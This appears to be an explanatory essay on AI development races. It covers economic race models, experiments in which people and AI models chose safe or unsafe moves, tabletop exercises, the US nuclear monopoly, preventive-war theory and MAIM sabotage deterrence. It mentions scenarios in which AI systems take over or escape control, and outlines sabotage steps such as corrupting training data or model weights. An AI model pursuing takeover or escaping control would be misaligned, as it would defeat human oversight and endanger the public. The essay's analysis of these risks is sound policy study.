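Economists studied races long before AI, usually with a patent as the prize and no risk of disaster. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Drew Fudenberg and three co-authors, showed that even a tiny lead can make a rival give up if firms can observe each other's progress and the follower can't get ahead without first drawing level. The leader can respond whenever the follower speeds up, so the follower would spend money on research and still lose. Once the follower quits, the leader can slow down without losing the prize.

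The follower has reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog, which means overtaking the leader in a way the leader can't prevent. It might make a discovery that lets it skip a stage, or speed up before the leader notices.

AI looks much more like the race with leapfrogging. The lead in model capability has changed hands many times since early 2024, and followers can spend less to stay in the race by drafting behind the leader. Companies can also sell models that are not the best, so they don't need to win to earn money from their research. A Chinese developer may have government support even when the business case for continuing is weak. A small lead is therefore unlikely to make rivals give up in either contest.

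In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers added uncertainty about how fast each firm will progress. They found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh count both works among studies of how laggards become discouraged.

If a race carries no risk of disaster, these results favour pressing when rivals are close, because extra effort may discourage the follower and let the leader ease off. But if haste is dangerous, firms have the strongest incentive to take risks when the race is close. A leader that pauses until its rival catches up could bring back the most intense stage of the race, unless both have a reason to stay slow once they are level.

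### Pausing until safety or a rival catches up

Fudenberg and Andrew Koh give rivals such a reason by adding the risk of a shared disaster to this kind of race. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Every advance of the frontier could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

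Competition can push firms well past the point where a firm with no active rival would stop. With one set of the paper's parameters, a firm whose rival had not started would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two level firms could continue until about 3.5. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes further, because each knows its rival will stop too.

If each firm would be too slow to learn that the other had stopped, both may continue until there is a disaster. The same can happen if each suspects its rival will never stop. More transparency doesn't always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes attractive again only when detection is fast enough.

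*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. The firms are in danger whenever the more capable one is ahead of what safety research can handle, and a pause does not remove that danger until safety research catches up.

The model includes a strategy called pacing. A follower develops at full speed. The leader may advance for a while, but then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both advance only as fast as safety allows. In the alternative, racing, both firms always develop at full speed.

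Two thresholds for the risk of disaster determine which strategy can last:

lower threshold = (maximum speed − safety speed) × (gain from own progress − loss from rival's progress)

upper threshold = (maximum speed − safety speed) × gain from own progress

Suppose, hypothetically, that full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year, while its rival's full-speed development lowers it by 20 percent a year. Safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The risk thresholds are then 5 and 15 percent a year. Below 5 percent, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Above 15 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

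Between 5 and 15 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The leader's best choice depends on what its rival will do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing. If the rival also slows down once it catches up, both firms do better than they would in a race.

A leader whose capabilities are far beyond what safety research can handle may prefer to keep racing, because by pausing it would give up growth and still be exposed to danger for a long time. For such a leader, pausing becomes worthwhile sooner if safety research speeds up. In the example above, speeding up safety research from 50 to 80 percent of the maximum would lower the thresholds to 2 and 6 percent. A leader could therefore make pacing more attractive to both firms by moving researchers from capability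 to safety, though the model treats the speed of safety research as fixed.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm can keep a new model secret for six months. If it develops at full speed while its rival advances at half speed, it will have gained three months of progress by the time the rival finds out. Secrecy matters most when the risk of disaster is only just high enough to support pacing. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year, pacing can be sustained if the rival finds out within about six months when the risk is 5.5 percent a year, about one year when it is 6 percent, and nearly six years when it is 10 percent.

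Fudenberg and Koh conclude in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but teams in their model choose their safety only once, so the runner-up mainly uses information to decide how much safety to cut. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other throughout the race, so information lets them answer a rival that speeds up. This model is more realistic for most of the race because AI companies release models repeatedly. Near a decisive final step, however, firms may have no later chance to respond.

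### Which assumptions change the advice?

The models' advice changes most when they include a risk of disaster that the leader can reduce by waiting. In the patent races, which leave out this risk, a leader close to its rivals has good reason to press. Once the risk is added, the leader has to weigh it against the extra profit from moving faster. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, so a company that also cared about harm to the public should slow down at a lower level of risk than the model's thresholds suggest.

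A single large prize strengthens the incentive to take risks. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the final prize is worth 10,000 and each round pays 4. The prize averages 100 per round if the race lasts 100 rounds, so speed matters most, but only 0.01 per round if it lasts a million, so steady income matters more. A leader that expects AI to remain an ordinary market with repeated product releases has more reason to consolidate than one that expects a decisive breakthrough soon.

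Stafford and colleagues obtained similar results whether a disaster harmed both sides or only the side that caused it, although in the second case the leader no longer had a reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's argument, however, depends on the harm being shared. Shared harm gives a rival a selfish reason to slow down after catching up, so the leader loses less by pausing.

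None of these models lets a lead accelerate the leader's own research, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can be used to calculate the effect of a general acceleration. If AI doubled the maximum speed of both firms while safety research stayed at its old pace, racing firms would exceed the speed of safety research by three times as much as before. The thresholds in the example would rise from 5 and 15 percent a year to 15 and 45 percent, so the risk would have to be three times as high for pacing to remain attractive. Safety research would have to become three times as fast to bring the thresholds back down. Faster AI research could therefore strengthen the incentive to press unless it also made AI more dangerous or sped up safety research even more.

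The advice also changes if the follower is less careful than the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the follower's knowledge of safety grows only half as fast as the leader's. The follower's systems are then a separate source of catastrophe, and a leader that waits for the follower to catch up may let that less careful developer reach dangerous capabilities sooner. This is a reason to stay ahead, but staying ahead doesn't require the widest possible lead. The paper measures how many months a leader could halt and remain ahead, and the leader could spend some of those months on safety.

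At moderate levels of risk, the choice depends mainly on whether the leader expects its rival to slow down too. American companies have more reason to expect this of each other, because outside evaluators can inspect them and one law can bind them all. The US government knows less about Chinese developers' progress and has more reason to fear that they would continue at full speed. It would therefore need stronger evidence of danger than an American company facing a domestic rival would before giving up the same share of its lead.

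## How do people and AI models play when ahead or behind?

Race models predict what calculating players would do, but people may not calculate that way. In an experiment published in July 2026, people racing each other chose the risky option more than half the time, even when they could lose everything they had won. A rival's last move predicted a player's next move better than whether the player was ahead or behind. This suggests that a leader's restraint matters more than the paper's title implies, and a follower's fear of losing matters less.

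### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested people in a game based on Han and colleagues' model of unsafe play. Each player represented a company and raced against one other participant. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Nearly half came from South Africa, and the average age was under 29.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

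Unsafe moves created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer one. The chance was

risk of setback = share of moves that were unsafe × maximum risk

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

For example, suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and both players have played safely for four rounds, so each has four steps and four points. In the fifth round, one player chooses safe again, earns 0.6 points and reaches five steps. The other chooses unsafe, earns 2.4 points and reaches 5.5 steps. If the race ends there, the unsafe player wins and finishes with 106.4 points. Because one of its five moves was unsafe, it has a 12 percent risk of losing all its points, so its expected earnings are about 94 points. If both had played safely to the end, they would have tied with 55 points each.

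One unsafe move can earn a player many points, but both players do badly if they always choose unsafe and the risk is high. In a race of average length, two players who always choose safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent, and 7 if it is 90 percent.

Participants nevertheless chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and the 90 percent groups. The planned comparison of these two groups showed no significant difference. The 10 percent group, added later, chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. Before the race, participants also picked one of six gambles, some much riskier than others. The gamble they picked did not predict how they played, so the unsafe moves do not seem to have come mainly from people who liked taking risks.

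### Does falling behind make players reckless?

After these planned tests found nothing, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. They reported the effect of being ahead or behind as regression coefficients. The table converts the coefficients from their most detailed regression into the chance of an unsafe move. It assumes a hypothetical player who makes an unsafe move half the time when the race is level and both players have just played safely.

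| Previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both played safe | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Both played unsafe | 65% | 69% | 73% |

The rival's last move has the biggest effect on whether a player moves unsafely. In a level race, an unsafe move by the rival raises the chance of an unsafe reply by 15 percentage points if the player's own last move was safe, and by 24 points if it was unsafe. A one-step change in position shifts the chance by at most seven points.

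Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead if their own last move had been safe, and fewer if it had been unsafe. Even the effect after both players had played safe was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left players' first moves out of the regression. In a simpler regression that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe move. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore weak.

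Players get ahead by making unsafe moves, which makes it hard to measure how being ahead affects their play. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners had made unsafe moves 16 percentage points more often than losers. Habitual risk-takers are therefore more common among leaders, which could hide any tendency for players to become more cautious once ahead. To separate the effect of leading from players' existing habits, researchers would have to give some players a head start at random.

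The evidence that players copied each other is stronger, but it has a similar problem. When the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the effect of the rival's last move fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start.

If the copying is real, the table suggests that a follower one step behind would choose unsafe about 49 percent of the time against a leader that always played safely, compared with 65 percent against one that always played unsafely. The leader's restraint would make the follower more careful, but the leader would lose its lead. The follower would gain half a step roughly every second round and draw level after about four rounds.

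In the game, a player who finished behind could not suffer a setback, and no setback harmed anyone else. The experiment therefore can't test the fear, central to Stafford and colleagues' model, that a desperate laggard will deploy something dangerous and harm everyone. The players also had only a few pounds at stake and no board, investors or voters to answer to. How individuals respond to a rival over a few minutes is at best a clue to how companies or governments would respond over months.

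### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven AI models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Most were small, cheap models, though Claude Opus 5 was among the strongest available in the summer of 2026. Over the first five rounds, these were the shares of unsafe moves:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
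| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People varied much more from one another than repeated runs of the same model did. When the researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, people appeared in all 11, while all the Claude Opus 5 runs fell into just two. A model whose average is similar to the human one doesn't necessarily play like a person. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half its runs fitted none of the 11 patterns.

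Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. It probably also played safely at 60 percent, since it chose unsafe in 33 percent of rounds overall. Playing unsafely only at 10 percent is close to the best policy for two players who act alike, because two players who always play safely earn more than two who never do once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent. People barely changed their behaviour between 60 and 90 percent.

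The models also differed in what best predicted their next move. The best predictor was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

Pham and colleagues then ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Adding companies did not steadily increase unsafe play. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Han and colleagues' model predicts that more competitors make safe play less likely to spread in a short race. These results are a poor test of that prediction because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and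 number of companies.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano did take more risks when it was behind. It chose unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent in the middle and 33 percent in last place. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose unsafe more often as a leader (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues think this is probably because the companies that played unsafely had moved into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. Position made little difference to how GPT-5.4-nano played.

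The description of the executive affected play far more than being ahead or behind did. Among the models tested with all six descriptions, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. If a developer asked one of these models whether to press its lead, the answer might depend mostly on how the developer had described itself.

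It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Its share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third under the same rules, depending on the story around the game. A model can thus produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of who is winning. These results are better evidence about the models than about how a company's leaders would behave.

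### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises come closer to the decisions a leading developer or government would face, because players can negotiate, hide their plans and break agreements. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and developers such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Baidu while AI becomes steadily more powerful. The game began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained firmer rules in 2019. Its three lead facilitators have drawn lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, over nearly four years from September 2020. Their findings are based on their own reflections, so they are expert judgements about what tended to happen rather than measurements of how often a leader chose to race.

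Players of one game published detailed accounts of a leader's choice between holding back and racing on. After six simulated years of negotiation, the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent agreed to stop most research on AI capabilities and work on safety. The agreement had no referee, and other companies, which the game master controlled, had not signed it. Meanwhile, China secretly built up its ability to carry out cyberattacks until it was close to winning the game.

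Alphabet had the most AI researchers and had done the most safety work. Its player worried that a company outside the agreement would develop transformative AI first. The American players, alarmed by China's cyber lead, agreed to overlook cyberweapons research by Alphabet. Alphabet instead openly began work on AI with human-level decision-making. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build such a system, it should be the developer that had done the most for safety.

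China responded by attacking Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The attack left Alphabet with so few researchers that its attempt to complete the system failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, but China still gained a decisive advantage. China then spent years checking its own AI before deploying it safely.

In this game, the developer that was ahead in AI broke the agreement because it feared the developers behind it. Fear can therefore make leaders, as well as followers, abandon restraint. If an agreement leaves out some competitors, the leader has reason to suspect that waiting will only let those competitors win.

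The rules also encouraged this outcome. A team could win by staying three points ahead of every other team for one round in military, cyber, financial or diplomatic power, and the teams could not all win together. One American player later regretted agreeing to break the deal, since another team's victory would have been better than a catastrophe for everyone. China's player had played before, expected the others to be cooperative, and planned to exploit that. Real officials might have been more suspicious from the beginning.

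Other exercises involve only one side. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND scenario in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended how the government should respond to an AI crisis. This format can show how people in those roles weigh their options, but not how a rival would react to their decision.

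Two exercises by the AI Futures Project compare a cautious leader with a cautious follower more directly. In the first, a competent US president who was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and humans kept control. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second, China was the cautious and competent country, while American developers behaved as the players expected them to in real life, and the AI systems took over. A participant in both exercises explained that China had little to offer the United States in return for slowing down, because the Americans were ahead and had far more compute.

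Caution changed the outcome when the leader showed it in the first game, but not when the follower did in the second. But each scenario was played only once in this comparison, and the organisers' assumptions about AI shaped both results. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively.

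## How do rivals respond to a leader that presses?

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew the monopoly was temporary. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, while others wanted to give it up in exchange for international control of atomic energy. The United States never attacked and failed to secure international control, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb sooner than most officials had expected.

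### The American nuclear monopoly

Estimates of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last differed widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost a year before the CIA's earliest date.

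The success of the American atomic bomb spurred the Soviet Union on. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, credits the quick Soviet progress to hard work, to spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and to American scientists' published description of their methods. In discussions of AI, this kind of reliance on a leader's work is called drafting.

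The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The stockpile grew to nearly 300 bombs by June 1950, so the United States was far better able to fight an atomic war after losing its monopoly than before.

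Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it disappeared. Groves wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted the West to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control. In August 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews still publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, but the Truman administration disowned his speech.

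The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in *A "Wasting Asset"*, a study of 1949 to 1954, that such ideas reached well beyond a few outspoken officials. He argues that the shifting balance affected policy. The United States avoided escalation early in the Korean War, when its leaders felt it was weak, and became more willing to risk it after rearming. In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether duty to future generations might require America to start a war at the best available moment.

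Yet no president acted on these ideas, and officials argued against them in formal reviews. Paul Nitze of the State Department led a review of American strategy from February to April 1950. He answered only to the secretary of state and the president, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. In his report, he rejected a surprise attack because many Americans would find it repugnant and it probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Europe and Asia. Trachtenberg's evidence shows that a shrinking lead tempts its holder to strike, but in this case the drawbacks outweighed the temptation.

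Washington pressed its technological lead instead. In January 1950 President Truman announced work on a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later, a shorter gap than with the atomic bomb.

The other course, international control, had failed by then. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and could inspect any country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

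The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, banning the weapons first and introducing controls afterwards. Weapons and Warfare explains that Moscow thought the plan would hinder its own programme early on, while the Americans might still find a way to keep their arsenal at a late stage. Moscow had no way to enforce an American promise to disarm years later.

### Why a declining state may attack

The same problem of promises is central to the theory of preventive war. War is destructive, so both sides would always prefer some peaceful division to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains that states may fight anyway because a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later.

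Suppose two states share something worth 100. A war would destroy 20 and give the winner the remaining 80. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, but only a 30 percent chance once its rival has grown.

| Choice | Value to the declining state | Value to the rising state |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 48 | 32 |
| Share equally for good | 50 | 50 |
| Wait and bargain after the shift | 44 at best | 56 |

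Both states would be better off sharing equally than fighting now. But after the shift, the rising state would have a 70 percent chance of winning 80 in a war, an expected value of 56, so it would no longer accept 50. The declining state foresees this and attacks, because it can expect 48 from war now and only 44 from waiting. It does so even though both states know everything about each other and neither wants war for its own sake.

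If both states care enough about the distant future, the declining state fights when

shift in the odds × (1 − share destroyed) > share destroyed

In the example, the shift is 30 percentage points, and 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which exceeds 0.2. A shift of 20 points would give only 0.16, so the state would wait.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model by James Fearon in which one state gives up territory to a rival piece by piece, and each piece makes the rival stronger. The two never fight as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. A lead in AI that grows by a few weeks a year should therefore alarm a rival less than one that might suddenly grow several times larger.

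In reply to the theory, *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that shifts in power don't lead to war if countries can negotiate over the sources of their power, for example by abandoning an arms programme or creating a demilitarised zone. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on chips or on the largest training runs.

*When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's summary of a study with Alexandre Debs, points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment. If rivals can see the investment clearly, the investing state knows it would provoke an attack and holds back, so war requires rivals to be uncertain about what that state is doing. Both replies depend on knowing what the other side is building, which is even harder with software than with missiles.

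### When both sides fear decline

A follower in AI might tolerate being seven months behind for decades, but not a jump by the leader that left it permanently inferior. A leader whose lead is shrinking has a motive to act before the lead is gone, the same motive that worried the officials Trachtenberg studied. In Powell's example, one state's loss of power is the other's gain, so only one side can be in decline, but two real governments can each believe that they are about to lose.

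*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that rivals are likely to disagree about their relative strength, because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two countries might go to war, each expecting to win. A race could also lead governments to automate more military decisions, which would leave less time to correct a mistake in a crisis.

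Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over an activity that looks harmless. These reasons would be weaker if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States has risked nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The two countries might also fight over Taiwan anyway, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

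Powell's formula gives a rough idea of how nuclear weapons affect the case for preventive war. If a war would destroy more than half of what two states value, even preventing a shift from certain victory to certain defeat wouldn't justify it. By the same reasoning, a covert cyberattack that destroyed only 2 percent would be worthwhile to prevent a shift of little more than two percentage points. The formula overstates the case for sabotage, because a war in the model settles the contest for good, whereas sabotage delays the target and may provoke retaliation. Even so, a leader that presses should probably expect hacking and spying long before a missile attack.

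Rivals' responses also depend heavily on what their leaders believe about AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that could tempt states to attack. Import AI, discussing a later version of the study, concludes that teaching policymakers how powerful AI could become may make a preventive attack more likely.

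According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. This doubt may keep Beijing calm for now, but it also means that Beijing could change its mind suddenly, when the American lead is already growing fast.

Companies face a much weaker version of this problem than states do. States can't make binding promises because no authority stands above them, but two American companies can sign a contract that a court will enforce. A company that expects its rival to pull ahead may cut its safety work or try to hire the rival's researchers, but it can't lawfully attack the rival's data centres.

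### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage could discourage countries from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

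Suppose one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. The rivals have reason to disable the project in either case, and a country that knows this should not start one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of steps that rivals could take:

1. Espionage: agents read the developer's internal messages and find out what to target.
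2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers quietly corrupt training data or a model's weights, so that an expensive training run gives a poor result.
3. Open cyberattacks: hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks: missiles or bombs hit the data centres. The paper considers this step probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

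Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default, because large data centres are hard to protect. No current defence can reliably shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

#### Can rivals see what is happening?

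MAIM works only if each side can tell when the other is close to a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to be enough at first, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let spies into most companies. They want inspections later, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to the rules. IAPS agrees that American companies probably can't stop China from following their technical progress.

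Rivals can follow a leader's progress more easily than they can interpret it. Even METR's evaluators, who worked inside Anthropic with its cooperation, were unsure whether the company's acceleration would soon hit a bottleneck. A foreign intelligence service with some stolen messages would usually know less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

#### What would justify an attack?

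The paper rejects artificial general intelligence as a threshold because people define it in so many ways. It focuses mainly on "intelligence recursion", its term for recursive self-improvement without human researchers. It also recommends that rivals spare data centres that only serve customers.

That threshold is clearer, but a leading developer could press all the way to it gradually. AI might do a quarter of the research one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after, without any single step that seemed worth an attack. Fearon's result that small shifts don't start fights would apply here. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining thresholds is difficult, and list it among the problems that need continual adjustment and have no final solution.

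#### Would sabotage stay limited?

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the *Triple Risk* paper, warn that deterrence of this kind could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect themselves against hackers and insiders, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. They also doubt that deterrence could do more than slow AI progress.

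Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point about delay. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope governments will use it to agree on inspections and eventually on slow, jointly supervised development. To prevent escalation, they want each side to explain in advance how it would respond to specific acts. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, and developing better cyberweapons so that nobody has to use missiles. They say they are describing incentives that states already have, not calling for attacks.

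These measures could help, but they assume that each side will interpret the other's actions correctly. Large training runs often fail without any interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues say gives an attacker useful cover. But a country may also blame its rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. If the cover works, the target never learns of the attack and so has no reason to hold back next time.

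MAIM also conflicts with securing models against hostile states, a common way to consolidate a lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security that would stop well-funded terrorists but not the most capable governments, since rivals who can't see into a project may assume the worst. Moving training to isolated computers makes both theft and sabotage harder, and Beijing might see the move as ordinary caution or as preparation for a breakthrough.

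Some critics therefore propose alternatives to threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to strengthen its ability to withstand hostile uses of AI, whoever is ahead and however fast the technology advances. Both proposals would give a follower less reason to attack, though neither would stop a leader determined to press.

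### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race typically assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and argues that they imply three dangers.

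Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival aware of the stakes would see the American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. If the rival could spy on the project, it might copy the results and keep pace instead. Secrecy strong enough to prevent copying would make an attack more attractive. Katzke and Futerman also cite the Intelligence Rising games, in which teams that were behind regularly resorted to military force.

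The second danger is that the United States would lose control of the system, which would be catastrophic with an AI that could defeat every army. To give a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve very quickly, before others caught up, and developers would have the least time to make it safe during that period. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would also have overwhelming power at home.

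Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

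A second example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which the US government considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman agree that a government concerned only with its own survival would build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build, compared with 11 percent in the first example.

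This example leaves out the other two dangers. If building also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, and the two risks were independent, the total risk of disaster would rise to 23.5 percent. Holding back would then be safer even with a 20 percent chance that China went ahead. The argument therefore depends on how likely war and loss of control are, which the two assumptions alone don't establish.

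The United States might have reason to race even if China hadn't yet recognised the importance of superintelligence, though Katzke and Futerman say it wouldn't. Washington might want to finish before China recognised it, or might fear that China would build a dangerous system by accident. IAPS's point about Chinese scepticism suggests that China may indeed not have recognised it yet. A leader could then believe that it had a brief chance to win without provoking an attack, and would be strongly tempted to press.

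Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying compliance with an agreement, because the data centres needed for superintelligence would be too large to hide. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. MIRI's estimates of falling compute needs suggest that much less computing power may soon be enough. An agreement based on counting large data centres would need frequent revision.

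Katzke and Futerman argue against an all-out race to superintelligence, which they explicitly separate from keeping a general technological advantage. Their argument doesn't count against better chips, wider use of AI or safer models, so it doesn't apply to most of what a leader does to consolidate.

### Who would hold the power?

People who want the United States to win usually say they want to protect democracy from an authoritarian China. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could endanger democracy too. An AI system that gave the country a decisive advantage over other states would give the few people in charge of it, in a company or the government, a similar advantage over everyone else at home, which would make a coup much easier.

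One traditional safeguard is that people can refuse illegal orders. An army of AI systems might not refuse them unless its developers had trained it to put the law above its operators' wishes. Katzke and Futerman think a race would make such training less likely, since the project would be hurried and secret, with little time for public debate.

The obvious reply is that a Chinese victory could do the same, and that power in China is already highly concentrated. Katzke and Futerman partly agree. They prefer a world dominated by the United States, provided the country remains a democracy, to one dominated by China or Russia. The danger at home is therefore not enough reason for the United States to let China win. But a country could stay ahead and still accept outside auditors, divide control of its most powerful systems among several institutions, and train those systems to refuse unlawful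 commands. These measures take time, so a leader seeking the widest possible gap would be reluctant to adopt them.

The reply is much less persuasive for a company. If one American developer overtakes another, the national lead may hardly change, but power becomes more concentrated. A company can't justify pressing its lead over domestic competitors just by pointing to China. It would have to show that those competitors were less careful, or that its own advance also widened the American lead.

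### Where the nuclear comparison fails

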